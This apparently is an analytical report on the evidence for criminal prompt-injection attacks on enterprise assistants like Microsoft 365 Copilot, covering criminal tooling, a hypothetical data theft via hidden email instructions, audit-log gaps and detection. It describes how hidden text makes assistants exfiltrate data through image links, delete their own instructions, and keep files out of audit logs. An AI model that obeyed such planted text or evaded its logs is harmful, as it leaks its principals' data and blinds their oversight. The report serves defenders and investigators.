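*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing ready-made tools to target AI agents. Some criminals would probably look for such tools if they wanted to attack companies' assistants in large numbers. The underlying research is *Notes from Underground*, which the email-security company Proofpoint published in July.

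Proofpoint found advertisements on closed criminal forums for four tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint also published samples of what the tools are meant to produce. One is an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement that contains an instruction to send spreadsheets to an outside address. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would act on it, because of where the instruction sits in the file.

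The calendar invitation looks more practical because it can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. An assistant that summarizes the day's meetings would then read the attacker's instructions, which are written as a meeting agenda. The sample contains instructions to upload financial data and then delete the instructions themselves. Deleting them would make the attack harder to investigate.

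Proofpoint documents no sale, customer or victim. The advertisements are evidence that somebody hopes to sell these tools, and the samples show that at least some of them exist. The samples do not count as attempted attacks, because nobody has shown that a criminal sent one to a company. Proofpoint says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from researchers and speculation, and that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

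The price of $150 a month is weak evidence of how well the tools work. Subscribers may be paying only for a way to put white text into an email, which anyone can do without special software. Getting an assistant to obey the text and send data out is harder, and Aim Labs took about three months to find a way to do it with Copilot.

There is better evidence that criminals want AI as a tool. *AI in the underground*, a 2026 survey of criminal forums by the security company Sophos, describes brokers selling access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, threads on getting around the models' safeguards, and advertisements for voice bots for telephone fraud. Some recruiters were looking for "prompt engineers". Sophos takes this to mean specialists who can run AI on a criminal's behalf, though the term could also suggest people who write prompt injections.

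This trade could raise the number of reported attacks on AI. A thief who can sell access to a model has a reason to break into a company's cloud account, and the company may later report the break-in to a survey as an attack on its AI.

Sellers on these forums often exaggerate, and Sophos did not test the tools it describes. Rapid7, another security company, found little independent verification of what one advertised criminal chatbot, GhostGPT, can do. It also describes how people kept using the name of another chatbot, WormGPT, after its creator shut down the original in August 2023.

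Forum posts can also understate demand. Sophos points out that some criminals may be experimenting without joining the discussions. A group with a working attack on Copilot would have little reason to rent it to strangers for $150 a month, since each new user would make Microsoft more likely to notice and fix the flaw.

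## How an attack on an assistant would be recognized

If criminals are secretly using a working attack on Copilot, the evidence would have to come from their victims' and Microsoft's records. A hypothetical case shows what those records might contain.

Dana is a buyer at a furniture maker that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. She receives an email that seems to come from a fabric supplier but contains hidden instructions for Copilot. The next day she asks Copilot when the new fabric will arrive. Copilot retrieves the email and follows the hidden instructions. It opens two confidential price lists and puts some of the prices into the web address of an image in its answer. Dana's browser requests the image, which sends the prices to the attacker. Microsoft blocks the known versions of this trick, so the attacker has found a new one, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak.

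### The theft in the records

| Step | Possible record | Who holds it | How long it lasts by default | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Mail-tracking data and the email itself | Customer | 90 days for the tracking data; the email until somebody deletes it | Suppliers write every day |
| Dana asks her question | Copilot audit record, plus a copy of the text in her mailbox | Customer | 180 days for the audit record; company policy decides for the text | It is an ordinary question |
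| Copilot opens the price lists | List of files in the same audit record | Customer | 180 days | Dana may open these files, and Copilot searches files all day |
| Her browser requests the image | Web proxy or device log, if there is one | Customer or its network provider | Varies | Browsers load images constantly |
| A trusted online service forwards the request to the attacker | Server log | The service's owner, such as Microsoft | Not public | Forwarding requests is the service's job |

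The audit record is the most useful of these. Microsoft creates one for each exchange with Copilot if the customer has auditing switched on. It lists the user, the time, the program, and the emails and files that Copilot used, along with any sensitivity labels. It contains only ID numbers for the question and answer, not their text. The text is stored in hidden folders in the employee's mailbox, according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*.

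How long records are kept matters because companies often discover thefts late. For users with an E5 license, one of its more expensive plans, Microsoft keeps mail, file and sign-in records for a year. It keeps Copilot's own records, which it classes as "all other activities", for 180 days unless the customer sets a different period. If Dana's company learned after seven months that a competitor knew its prices, it might still have the email and her sign-in history, but not the record connecting the email to the price lists. A customer with default settings who first heard of EchoLeak when Aim published it on 11 June 2025 could search Copilot's records back only to about 13 December 2024, more than a year after Copilot went on sale.

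Legal risk also gives companies a reason to keep fewer records. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports the law firm Redgrave's concern that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the files Copilot had consulted, even briefly. In spring 2026 Microsoft began letting administrators set a separate retention period for Copilot conversations. Microsoft's *MC1238434* (2026) says this allows faster deletion. A company that deletes conversations sooner to limit its legal exposure may also delete its best evidence of an attack.

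Other assistants may leave fewer records than Copilot. Microsoft's audit system covers AI applications from other companies only if the customer turns on a paid option. Some attacks also leave little to record. In an example from Microsoft (2026), an analyst clicks a link to a news article and asks an unapproved AI tool to summarize it. The attacker has put an instruction after the # sign in the link, a part that browsers never send to the website. The tool copies the whole link into its prompt and writes a misleadingly negative summary. No data leaves the company, so there is no suspicious request to find.

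### Joining cause to effect

Each record in Dana's case shows ordinary work. To show that the email caused the leak, an investigator needs the text Copilot retrieved, any tool calls it made, the files it opened and the address that received the data. The audit record shows that Copilot used the supplier's email and the price lists for the same answer. But Microsoft documents no field that records why Copilot opened a file, so the record would look much the same if Dana had asked about prices herself.

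The attacker's web address could connect the email to the leak. If it appears in the email's hidden text, in Copilot's saved answer and in the network log, and the logged request also contains the prices, coincidence is very unlikely. But the address may be hard to spot. In SearchLeak, the 2026 attack on Copilot's search page, both the malicious link and the outgoing request used trusted Microsoft domains. The Next Web points out that a filter based on domain reputation would have let the link through.

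Microsoft published a playbook for such investigations in June 2026. Microsoft wrote in the announcement that security teams were already investigating Copilot activity ranging from "prompt injection attempts to unexpected data access". This suggests that suspicious events occur, but the announcement describes no specific cases or outcomes.

Investigators following the playbook first check who used Copilot and when, then which files and emails were involved, and finally any alerts. The trade site TechInformed quotes the playbook's warning that "Audit logs do not store full prompt and response text", so investigators have to get the text through other Microsoft tools. The playbook is also written for customers who have licensed several security products. Lepakshi (2025), in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*, explains that the table Microsoft recommends for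 searching Copilot activity stays empty unless the customer has connected one of those products, Defender for Cloud Apps.

In a conventional break-in, investigators can often prove the cause by repeating the attack. Microsoft warns that this is less reliable with AI because the same prompt may produce a different result on another day, so one failed attempt to reproduce the leak would prove little. It would be better to repeat Dana's question many times, with and without the hidden text, much as Nakibly and Babo did with the attacks they found on GitHub. A clear difference would show that the email can cause a leak, but it wouldn't prove that the email caused this one. Microsoft may also have changed the model or its filters since.

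An attack is easier to recognize in a laboratory test, where the records are complete. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, a simulated user mentions private details such as a passport number, then asks an agent to summarize an email that the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the details to the attacker's address. Google can score every trial because it has the conversation, the email and the agent's action, all of which Dana's company would have to recover.

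### Missing entries

Copilot's audit log has been unreliable. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without the file appearing in the log. He found that anyone could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a dishonest employee could have used the flaw to read files without being logged.

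Korman reported the flaw at once, and Copilot's behavior had changed by 10 July. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a number in the public register, and it told Korman on 14 August that it did not plan to inform customers. Microsoft first said it gives numbers only to flaws that customers must act on, which contradicted its 2024 promise to list critical cloud flaws. It then said the flaw was not critical. Korman accepts that this second reason fits Microsoft's policy but thinks the policy is wrong, since companies may rely on these logs for legal and compliance matters.

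The problem was at least a year old. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury drew attention to it at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. The headline's claim that Copilot "falsified" the logs is too strong, because the entries were incomplete but nobody found false ones. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it, and the log listed the files. The fix could not restore entries that were already missing.

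This weakens any check customers may have made for EchoLeak, which was unpatched during the same period. An attacker's email might have kept files out of the log by asking the assistant not to link to them, although nobody has shown this.

Another gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that four kinds of administrative change were leaving no record in August 2025. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, switched off its conversation logging and published the changes. An outsider could then have stolen data by questioning the agent anonymously. Anonymous conversations don't produce the usual Copilot audit record, so the company might have had no trace of the changes or the theft.

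Microsoft fixed all four in October 2025. By November, two were missing again, and they were still unreliable when Datadog published in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Both gaps make an empty log poor evidence that nothing happened, though neither is evidence of an attack.

### How well detection works

Until October 2025, customers' security teams could not see when Copilot's filters caught an injection. In *How Microsoft Defender helps security teams detect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft's Sharon Nakibly (2025) announced two new flags in the records, one for malicious prompts that a user types and one for hidden instructions in SharePoint files. The announcement does not mention email, the route in Dana's case, but according to Microsoft's current documentation, the second flag applies to any resource that Copilot accessed.

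The flags record failed attacks better than successful ones. Copilot is designed to block or ignore an injection once a classifier detects it, so a successful attack is usually one the classifier missed, and its record would contain no flag. A flag can also be wrong, and the playbook treats the flag for typed prompts as a potential signal rather than a confirmed attack.

There is little public evidence of how much these classifiers miss. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, explains that Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail with a defense on and then off, but gives no success rates. The post's only percentage is a 75% increase in the production of artificial attack examples. At least some injections have got through Microsoft's filters. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft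 Copilot*, reports a demonstration in which the security company Permiso added text to an email, altered Copilot's summary of it, and got Copilot to display believable security alerts that the attacker had written.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from a search for hidden text that Microsoft built for its email filter. It looked for a range of invisible characters that researchers had used to hide instructions from people while leaving them readable to AI models. The first version kept flagging emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis contain the same characters (Microsoft, 2026). After Microsoft excluded those emojis, most of the remaining hits came from mail-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers.

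The search flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Microsoft examined a sample and found ordinary phishing about business loans, with no instructions to an AI. The increase could have been mistaken for a sixtyfold rise in attacks on AI assistants. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters would not recognize the words. The campaign used this trick heavily for about three months and accounted for roughly 96% of the flagged volume.

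The search detected unusual characters well, but counting its hits as prompt injections would have been very misleading. Microsoft found no smuggled instructions, which is only weak evidence that they are rare in email, because it checked a sample and attackers have many other ways to hide text.

Microsoft has published queries for finding links designed to plant memories in an assistant. The queries match links to services such as Copilot or ChatGPT whose built-in prompts contain words like "remember", "trusted" or "cite". Versions for email, Teams messages and clicks can search up to 30 days of raw data. Microsoft gives no false-alarm rate, and a harmless link with a prompt to summarize an article and cite its sources would also match. A match proves only that a link arrived or that somebody clicked it, not that the assistant saved anything.

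A company can plant decoy records, such as a false price list or an unused password, and watch for anyone who tries to use them. This could produce few false alarms, because no employee has a reason to use the password. But Copilot might open a decoy file while answering an innocent question, so only the use of the file's contents outside the company would be suspicious. Published evidence on how well decoys catch hijacked assistants is hard to find.

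**Alerts on unusual behavior.** Microsoft began extending its monitoring of risky employees to AI agents in December 2025, according to *MC1200579* (2025). But it is hard to know what counts as unusual. The playbook suggests checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that heavy users, automated work and testing can all exceed that threshold. Dana's case, with one question and two files, would fall far below it. The playbook has a more specific test for agents built on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It checks for an alert that a model's answer contained a password or key, followed within an hour by someone listing the system's access keys.

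Agents also give analysts more to sort through. In CrowdStrike's data, either agents generate leads at 2.5 times the rate people do, or their leads are growing 2.5 times as fast, and many of these may come from legitimate work. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters analyzed about seven trillion events a day and sent customers 36,000 notifications in a year, or roughly one for every 70 billion events. At that volume, it would be easy to miss Copilot opening two files for an employee who is allowed to read them.

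### Why a recognized attack may stay private

Even if Dana's company works out what happened, it may not have to tell the public. Breach-notification laws generally protect personal data, but the attacker took prices. A publicly traded company may have to report a loss that matters to investors, and some contracts require a company to warn its customers. Otherwise, it can fix the problem without disclosing it. The Instagram takeovers are much better documented, partly because they affected people's accounts, which led Meta to notify state authorities.

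The company would probably tell Microsoft, but vendors' advisories describe flaws rather than victims. Microsoft might publish an entry if it rated the flaw critical, possibly long after the theft. According to United Nations University, Varonis reported CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, in December 2025, and Microsoft disclosed it on 18 August 2026. If a flaw in the business version took eight months to become public, customers with default settings would already have lost the Copilot records from before the flaw was reported.

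Flaws reported for a reward can also go without a public record. Google pays outside researchers who report new injection attacks, reproduces the attacks and enters them in an internal catalog. This helps Google fix its products, but outsiders can't use the catalog to learn which flaws existed or whether Google looked for earlier victims. Researchers may agree to delay publication to get the reward.

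The company could also get the cause wrong. Copilot acted with Dana's permissions, so the file records lead back to her. If the saved answer is gone and nobody looks for hidden text in a supplier's email, the company would naturally suspect a stolen password or a dishonest employee. The theft would then appear in a breach survey under stolen credentials or insiders. Conversely, an investigator who finds hidden text might blame Copilot when the thief had logged in with Dana's password and copied the price lists directly.

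Microsoft's *MC1422060* (2026), a notice to administrators, explains that the new email filter classifies prompt injections as "High Confidence Phish". The filter also gives them a separate detection label, so a customer can count them, but a report that uses only the main category would include them in its phishing total even though the filter identified them correctly.

### What would confirm a case

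A company could have good reason to act on much less evidence than this. To call Dana's case a confirmed attack on the scale from 0 to 4, an investigator would need nearly all of the following:

| Evidence | What it would establish | Needed from level |
|---|---|---|
| The original email, with its hidden text and technical sender details | An outsider sent the payload to the company | 2 |
| Answers from the company's security staff and any hired testers | The email was not part of an authorized test | 2 |
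| A Copilot record that lists the email among the sources for Dana's answer | Copilot retrieved the payload | 3 |
| The saved question and answer, or a log of Copilot's tool calls | Copilot did something that the payload requested and Dana did not | 3 |
| The list of files Copilot opened for that answer | Copilot had access to the stolen prices at that moment | 4 |
| A network or server record of the outgoing request, with the prices and the attacker's address | The data left the company by this route | 4 |
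| Sign-in and device records without signs of a stolen password, malware or direct copying | A more common kind of theft does not explain the loss | 4 |
| A statement from the company, Microsoft or an investigator that identifies the victim and the loss | People outside the investigation can check who is vouching for the case | 4 |

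## What the small number of confirmed cases implies

There is no known public case of a theft like the one at Dana's company, in which an outsider's hidden text makes an enterprise assistant leak company data. At least five explanations are possible, and each would imply something else as well.

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Attackers have cheaper methods | The same kinds of companies keep losing data in other ways |
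| Models and filters resist | Logs contain many failed attempts |
| Attacks happen unseen | A thorough search of old records would turn some up |
| Victims notice but keep quiet | Confidential surveys find cases that the news doesn't |
| Vendors fix hosted services before anyone can copy a published flaw | Attackers do better against AI software that customers run themselves |

Several of these reasons could be true together. How much they need to explain depends on how surprising the lack of public cases is.

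### How many attacks could stay hidden

Suppose every successful attack has the same probability, r, of becoming public. If N attacks succeed on average, about rN of them should become public, and the chance that none does is roughly e^(−rN). This chance drops to about 5% when rN reaches 3, so at 95% confidence, zero public cases are compatible with up to about 3/r successful attacks. If r is 2%, that is 150 attacks.

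The same formula can compare two guesses about the number of successful attacks per year. If r is 2%, the probability of a year with no public case is 1.8% with 200 attacks and 96% with two, so such a year is about 52 times as likely under the lower guess. If r is only 0.2%, the probabilities are 67% and 99.6%, so a year with no public case is only weak evidence for the lower guess.

| Chance that an attack becomes public (r) | Attacks compatible with no public case | How strongly a silent year favors 2 attacks over 200 |
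|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 20,000 to 1 |
| 2% | 150 | 52 to 1 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 1.5 to 1 |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured r. For an attack to become public, somebody has to notice the loss, trace it to the assistant and disclose it. If the chances of those steps are 20%, 50% and 20%, r is 2%. If the first two are instead 5% and 20%, r is 0.2%. Both sets of numbers are plausible, given how incomplete Copilot's logs have been.

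The Drift theft offers a rough check on the last step. By early September 2025, about 3% of the potentially affected companies had publicly confirmed the theft, though the share among real victims was probably higher. Drift's customers also heard about the theft from their supplier, and without such a warning r could easily be below 3%.

The conclusion also depends on prior beliefs. If someone initially thought 200 attacks a year was ten times as likely as two, a year with no confirmed cases should change their estimate by an amount that depends on r. They should now think two attacks is about five times as likely as 200 if r is 2%, but that 200 is still nearly seven times as likely as two if r is 0.2%. Recent attacks have also had less time to become public, so a lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence about autumn 2026 than about 2025.

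### Large campaigns and small ones

A campaign is much more likely to surface if it has many victims. If r is 2% for each victim and the victims are independent, a campaign against five firms would surface about 10% of the time, and one against 35 firms slightly more than half the time. A campaign against 700 firms would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of staying secret.

Victims of an attack on Copilot would not be fully independent in detecting and disclosing it, because they share a vendor, a set of filters and a logging system. If a flaw kept the theft out of everyone's logs, all 700 firms might miss it. In the extreme case, where either every victim goes public or none does, the campaign would surface only 2% of the time. But a single victim who complained to Microsoft could set off a search that found the others. This second effect is probably stronger for a large campaign,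 since people would have many chances to notice something odd if data were stolen from hundreds of firms.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that attacks reaching millions of people are hard to hide and alert both defenders and rival criminals. The lack of public cases is therefore fairly good evidence against mass theft through assistants, but poor evidence against a spy service reading the mail of only five companies.

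### Cheaper ways in

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, asked why most internet users escape harm despite terrible security habits. They treat an attack as a business that has to pay on average:

expected profit = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C

Here, s is the chance that a service provider, such as a bank, stops the fraud. Each p is the chance that the attack works on a particular target, and each G is what the attacker would gain from that target. C is the cost of attacking all the targets, including those where the attack fails.

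One example is a person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. If 1% of customers do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%, an attacker gets into one account per million people tried. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they share that one account. The password is still a bad one, but attackers can't make a living by guessing dogs' names.

The same arithmetic applies to an assistant, here with invented numbers. Suppose a criminal emails a payload to 10,000 employees, 30% of them use the assistant, and 5% of those users ask a question that retrieves the email. If the assistant obeys the payload 10% of the time and 5% of the resulting leaks contain something worth selling, the criminal can expect 0.75 useful thefts. The proceeds have to cover the work of finding a route past the vendor's defenses, which took Aim Labs about three months.

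Criminals may also pass up a profitable attack because they have a better one. Florêncio and Herley cite other researchers who found a clever way to use a stolen European bank card without its PIN. Criminals had little need for it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked that protection.

A stolen login is the equivalent of the American card for a company's mail. CrowdStrike found that break-ins by telephone fraud doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Monthly attempts at one kind of login phishing, in which the victim approves the attacker's device by entering a code, rose fifteenfold in six months. In one case, a criminal group stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. Someone who has Dana's login can search her mailbox directly or ask Copilot to do it.

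This is good support for the first explanation, at least for criminals who want money. However, the 2011 model has acknowledged limits. It covers consumers but not companies, and it excludes attackers who pursue one particular target or don't care about money. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attacking chosen targets is profitable only when their value is visible and concentrated in a few of them. That is seldom true of individuals, but companies with valuable assets, such as jet engine makers, are easy to identify.

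An attacker must also pick out the rich companies where the attack will work. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the example of an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to succeed when only one target in 10,000 is worth attacking. That attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the good targets as among the rest. Outsiders can easily see that a company is rich, but not whether its buyer will ask Copilot the right question tomorrow. The thief then has to find a customer for a furniture maker's price list. A spy service doesn't need a customer and may already employ people who know Copilot well. Cheaper methods can therefore explain why such attacks would be rare, but not why there would be none.

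### Whether the attacks fail

The small number of confirmed cases may mean that attackers are trying and failing. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* measures how often AI agents follow planted instructions during long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attacks' success rate ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, and averaged 34.9% across the 21 models in the original test. GPT-6 Astra followed the instructions in 7.6% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 10%.

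PromptArmor sells AI security services and designed its attacks to beat the strongest models, so most criminals would probably do worse. A finished product can also add filters that the model alone lacks. Even so, a 2.4% success rate offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who got the model to read 100 payloads would have a 91% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because a payload that fails once will often fail again.

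If there are few confirmed cases mainly because assistants resist attacks, there should be many failed attempts on record. Searches of public places have found few attempts of any kind. Khodayari and colleagues found four web payloads aimed at secrets, and Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks on GitHub. This suggests that attackers have rarely tried, not that they have often failed. Corporate email could be different. A count of the data-theft payloads quarantined by Microsoft's new email filter should show whether it is, and would be more useful here than another benchmark.

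### Most flaws never lead to a known attack

Like AI assistants, software in general has many known flaws and few known attacks. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports a count by VulnCheck, a company that tracks such attacks, which found that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 software flaws published in 2025. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) says that attack code existed for more than 10,000 of those flaws, although much of the AI-written code was broken or fake. So at most about 4% of the flaws with attack code were known to have been exploited by the end of the year.

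The share of published flaws that have been exploited is higher over a longer period. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* puts it at about 6%, and NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a study that found 5%.

All these percentages are rough. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counts 57,883 new flaws and 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, but warns against dividing one number by the other. More organizations can now issue identification numbers for flaws, which inflates the first count. The second count uses the date a flaw was listed as exploited, which may be long after the attack.

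Suppose researchers have published ten serious flaws in enterprise assistants, and each has a 6% chance of being exploited. The chance that attackers used none of them is 54%. At 1% per flaw, it is 90%. So the lack of a known attack would not be surprising even if criminals found assistants just as attractive as other software. With 50 flaws at 6% each, the chance would fall to about 5%, and the lack of a known attack would be harder to attribute to chance.

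An average may be misleading for flaws as serious as EchoLeak. Microsoft's researchers report in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group of flaws. A flaw that opens mailboxes at thousands of companies could plausibly belong to that group.

### Why attackers can't copy most Copilot flaws

CrowdStrike's figures on speed are compatible with the low base rates. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed of flaws with public attack code came within 48 hours of the code's release. That figure is a share of attacks, while the 1% is a share of flaws, so attackers can ignore the great majority of flaws and still quickly exploit the few they want. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Rapid7's data.

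Attackers rush to exploit new flaws before customers install the fix. A recent example is OpenEMR, a medical records program that clinics can run on their own servers. VulnCheck set up vulnerable copies in seven countries as decoys. It reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) that attackers began using five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving identification numbers on 8 November. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days.

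Attackers have no time to exploit a published Copilot flaw if Microsoft repairs its servers before publication, as it did with EchoLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), from the network-security company Cato Networks, described three more ways to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an email on 3 December 2026. As in EchoLeak, the attack starts only when the employee asks Copilot something. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the researchers know of no real attacks, and Microsoft fixed the first route on 17 September and the last on 15 November, 18 days before publication.

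News coverage can make these demonstrations look like confirmed attacks. The full headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", though the hackers were Cato's researchers. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) is about SearchLeak, which Varonis found.

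Early repair convincingly explains the lack of copycats, though there are exceptions, such as the Rovo attack that PromptArmor published while it still worked. More importantly, a repair can't stop somebody who found the flaw first. In VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026), 29% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in 2025 showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication. If attackers eventually use 6% of flaws and exploit 29% of those early, slightly under 2% of all flaws would see an early attack. Among ten assistant flaws, the chance of at least one early attack would be 16%.

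Langflow seems to support the repair explanation, since customers run it themselves and attackers went after one of its flaws within a day. But attacks on Langflow are also easier to observe than attacks on Copilot, because anyone can set up a vulnerable Langflow server as a decoy. A researcher could give a decoy mailbox a Copilot license, but Copilot would be running Microsoft's current version, and the mailbox would catch only attackers who happened to write to it. The contrast between the two products could come from faster repairs to Copilot, poorer visibility into attacks on it, or both.

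### Unseen or undisclosed

VulnCheck counted 118 different sources that were each the first to report an attack on some flaw in ordinary software in 2025. With Copilot, only the vendor can see across all customers, so it is plausible that a few attacks have gone unseen, but this is not evidence that any happened.

Slightly more evidence exists on attacks that victims noticed but kept quiet about. In IBM's 2025 study, about 13 of the 600 breached organizations (2.2%) named prompt injection. If the same share applied to the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, that would be about 480 cases in a year. For none of them to become public, the chance of a case becoming public (r) would have to be below about 0.6%.

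Such a low r is possible for small incidents but less plausible for hundreds of real data thefts, because some of those would have involved personal data and a legal duty to report. More likely, many of the incidents in IBM's survey were minor. The evidence fits a handful of undisclosed thefts much better than it fits hundreds.

### The cases for calm and for alarm

Condon told CyberScoop that too many defenders and researchers focus on flaws and "unsubstantiated exploit concepts" that aren't worth their time. She was talking about software in general, but her argument also applies to assistants. Stolen logins have thousands of victims, and a security team has less time to deal with them if it spends its year on hidden text in emails, which has no known victim.

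Her colleague Patrick Garrity is also calm about flaws found with AI. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), Garrity counts 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 that researchers found with AI. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Garrity thinks that, so far, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find its flaws first. The same data include known attacks on AI gateways, agents and workflow tools, so Garrity's calm doesn't extend to every product that companies use to build agents.

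One reply to Condon is that, according to her own report, 56.4% of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used were discovered because somebody was already attacking them. Defenders who wait for a confirmed case before acting will respond late to attacks of that kind. The 1% base rate also comes mostly from software that outsiders can observe.

Google makes the best case for alarm, in the same post that found little sophistication in attacks on the web. Like Florêncio and Herley, its researchers reason from costs and benefits. Prompt injection used to be exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't reliably do what the attacker wanted. AI systems are now more capable, which makes them more valuable to hijack, and attackers can automate their work with AI agents. In the profit formula, p and G go up while C goes down. If an AI agent can do in a day what took Aim's specialists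 three months, the argument that attackers have cheaper methods becomes much weaker. Google expects attempts to grow in both scale and sophistication "in the near future".

This seems right about the direction, but Google gives neither a date nor an amount. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a prediction of an attack with no time limit can come true but can never be proven false, because the attack could still come. Herley mentions using a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, which doesn't disprove a warning that someone will guess it.

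With so few confirmed cases, companies accumulate defenses. A company may add a control after seeing a new demonstration, but no number of years without an incident can prove that the control was unnecessary. A company can also learn little from its own experience about whether a defense works. Herley calculates that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, a test of any defense would probably have to follow millions of users for several years.

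The claim that attacks on assistants are happening unseen has the same weakness unless somebody says where to look. Microsoft could search its remaining records for thefts by the routes that EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak used, and publish the number it found, even if that number is zero. If the search would catch 80% of those thefts, a result of zero would lower the upper limit from 150 to about four.
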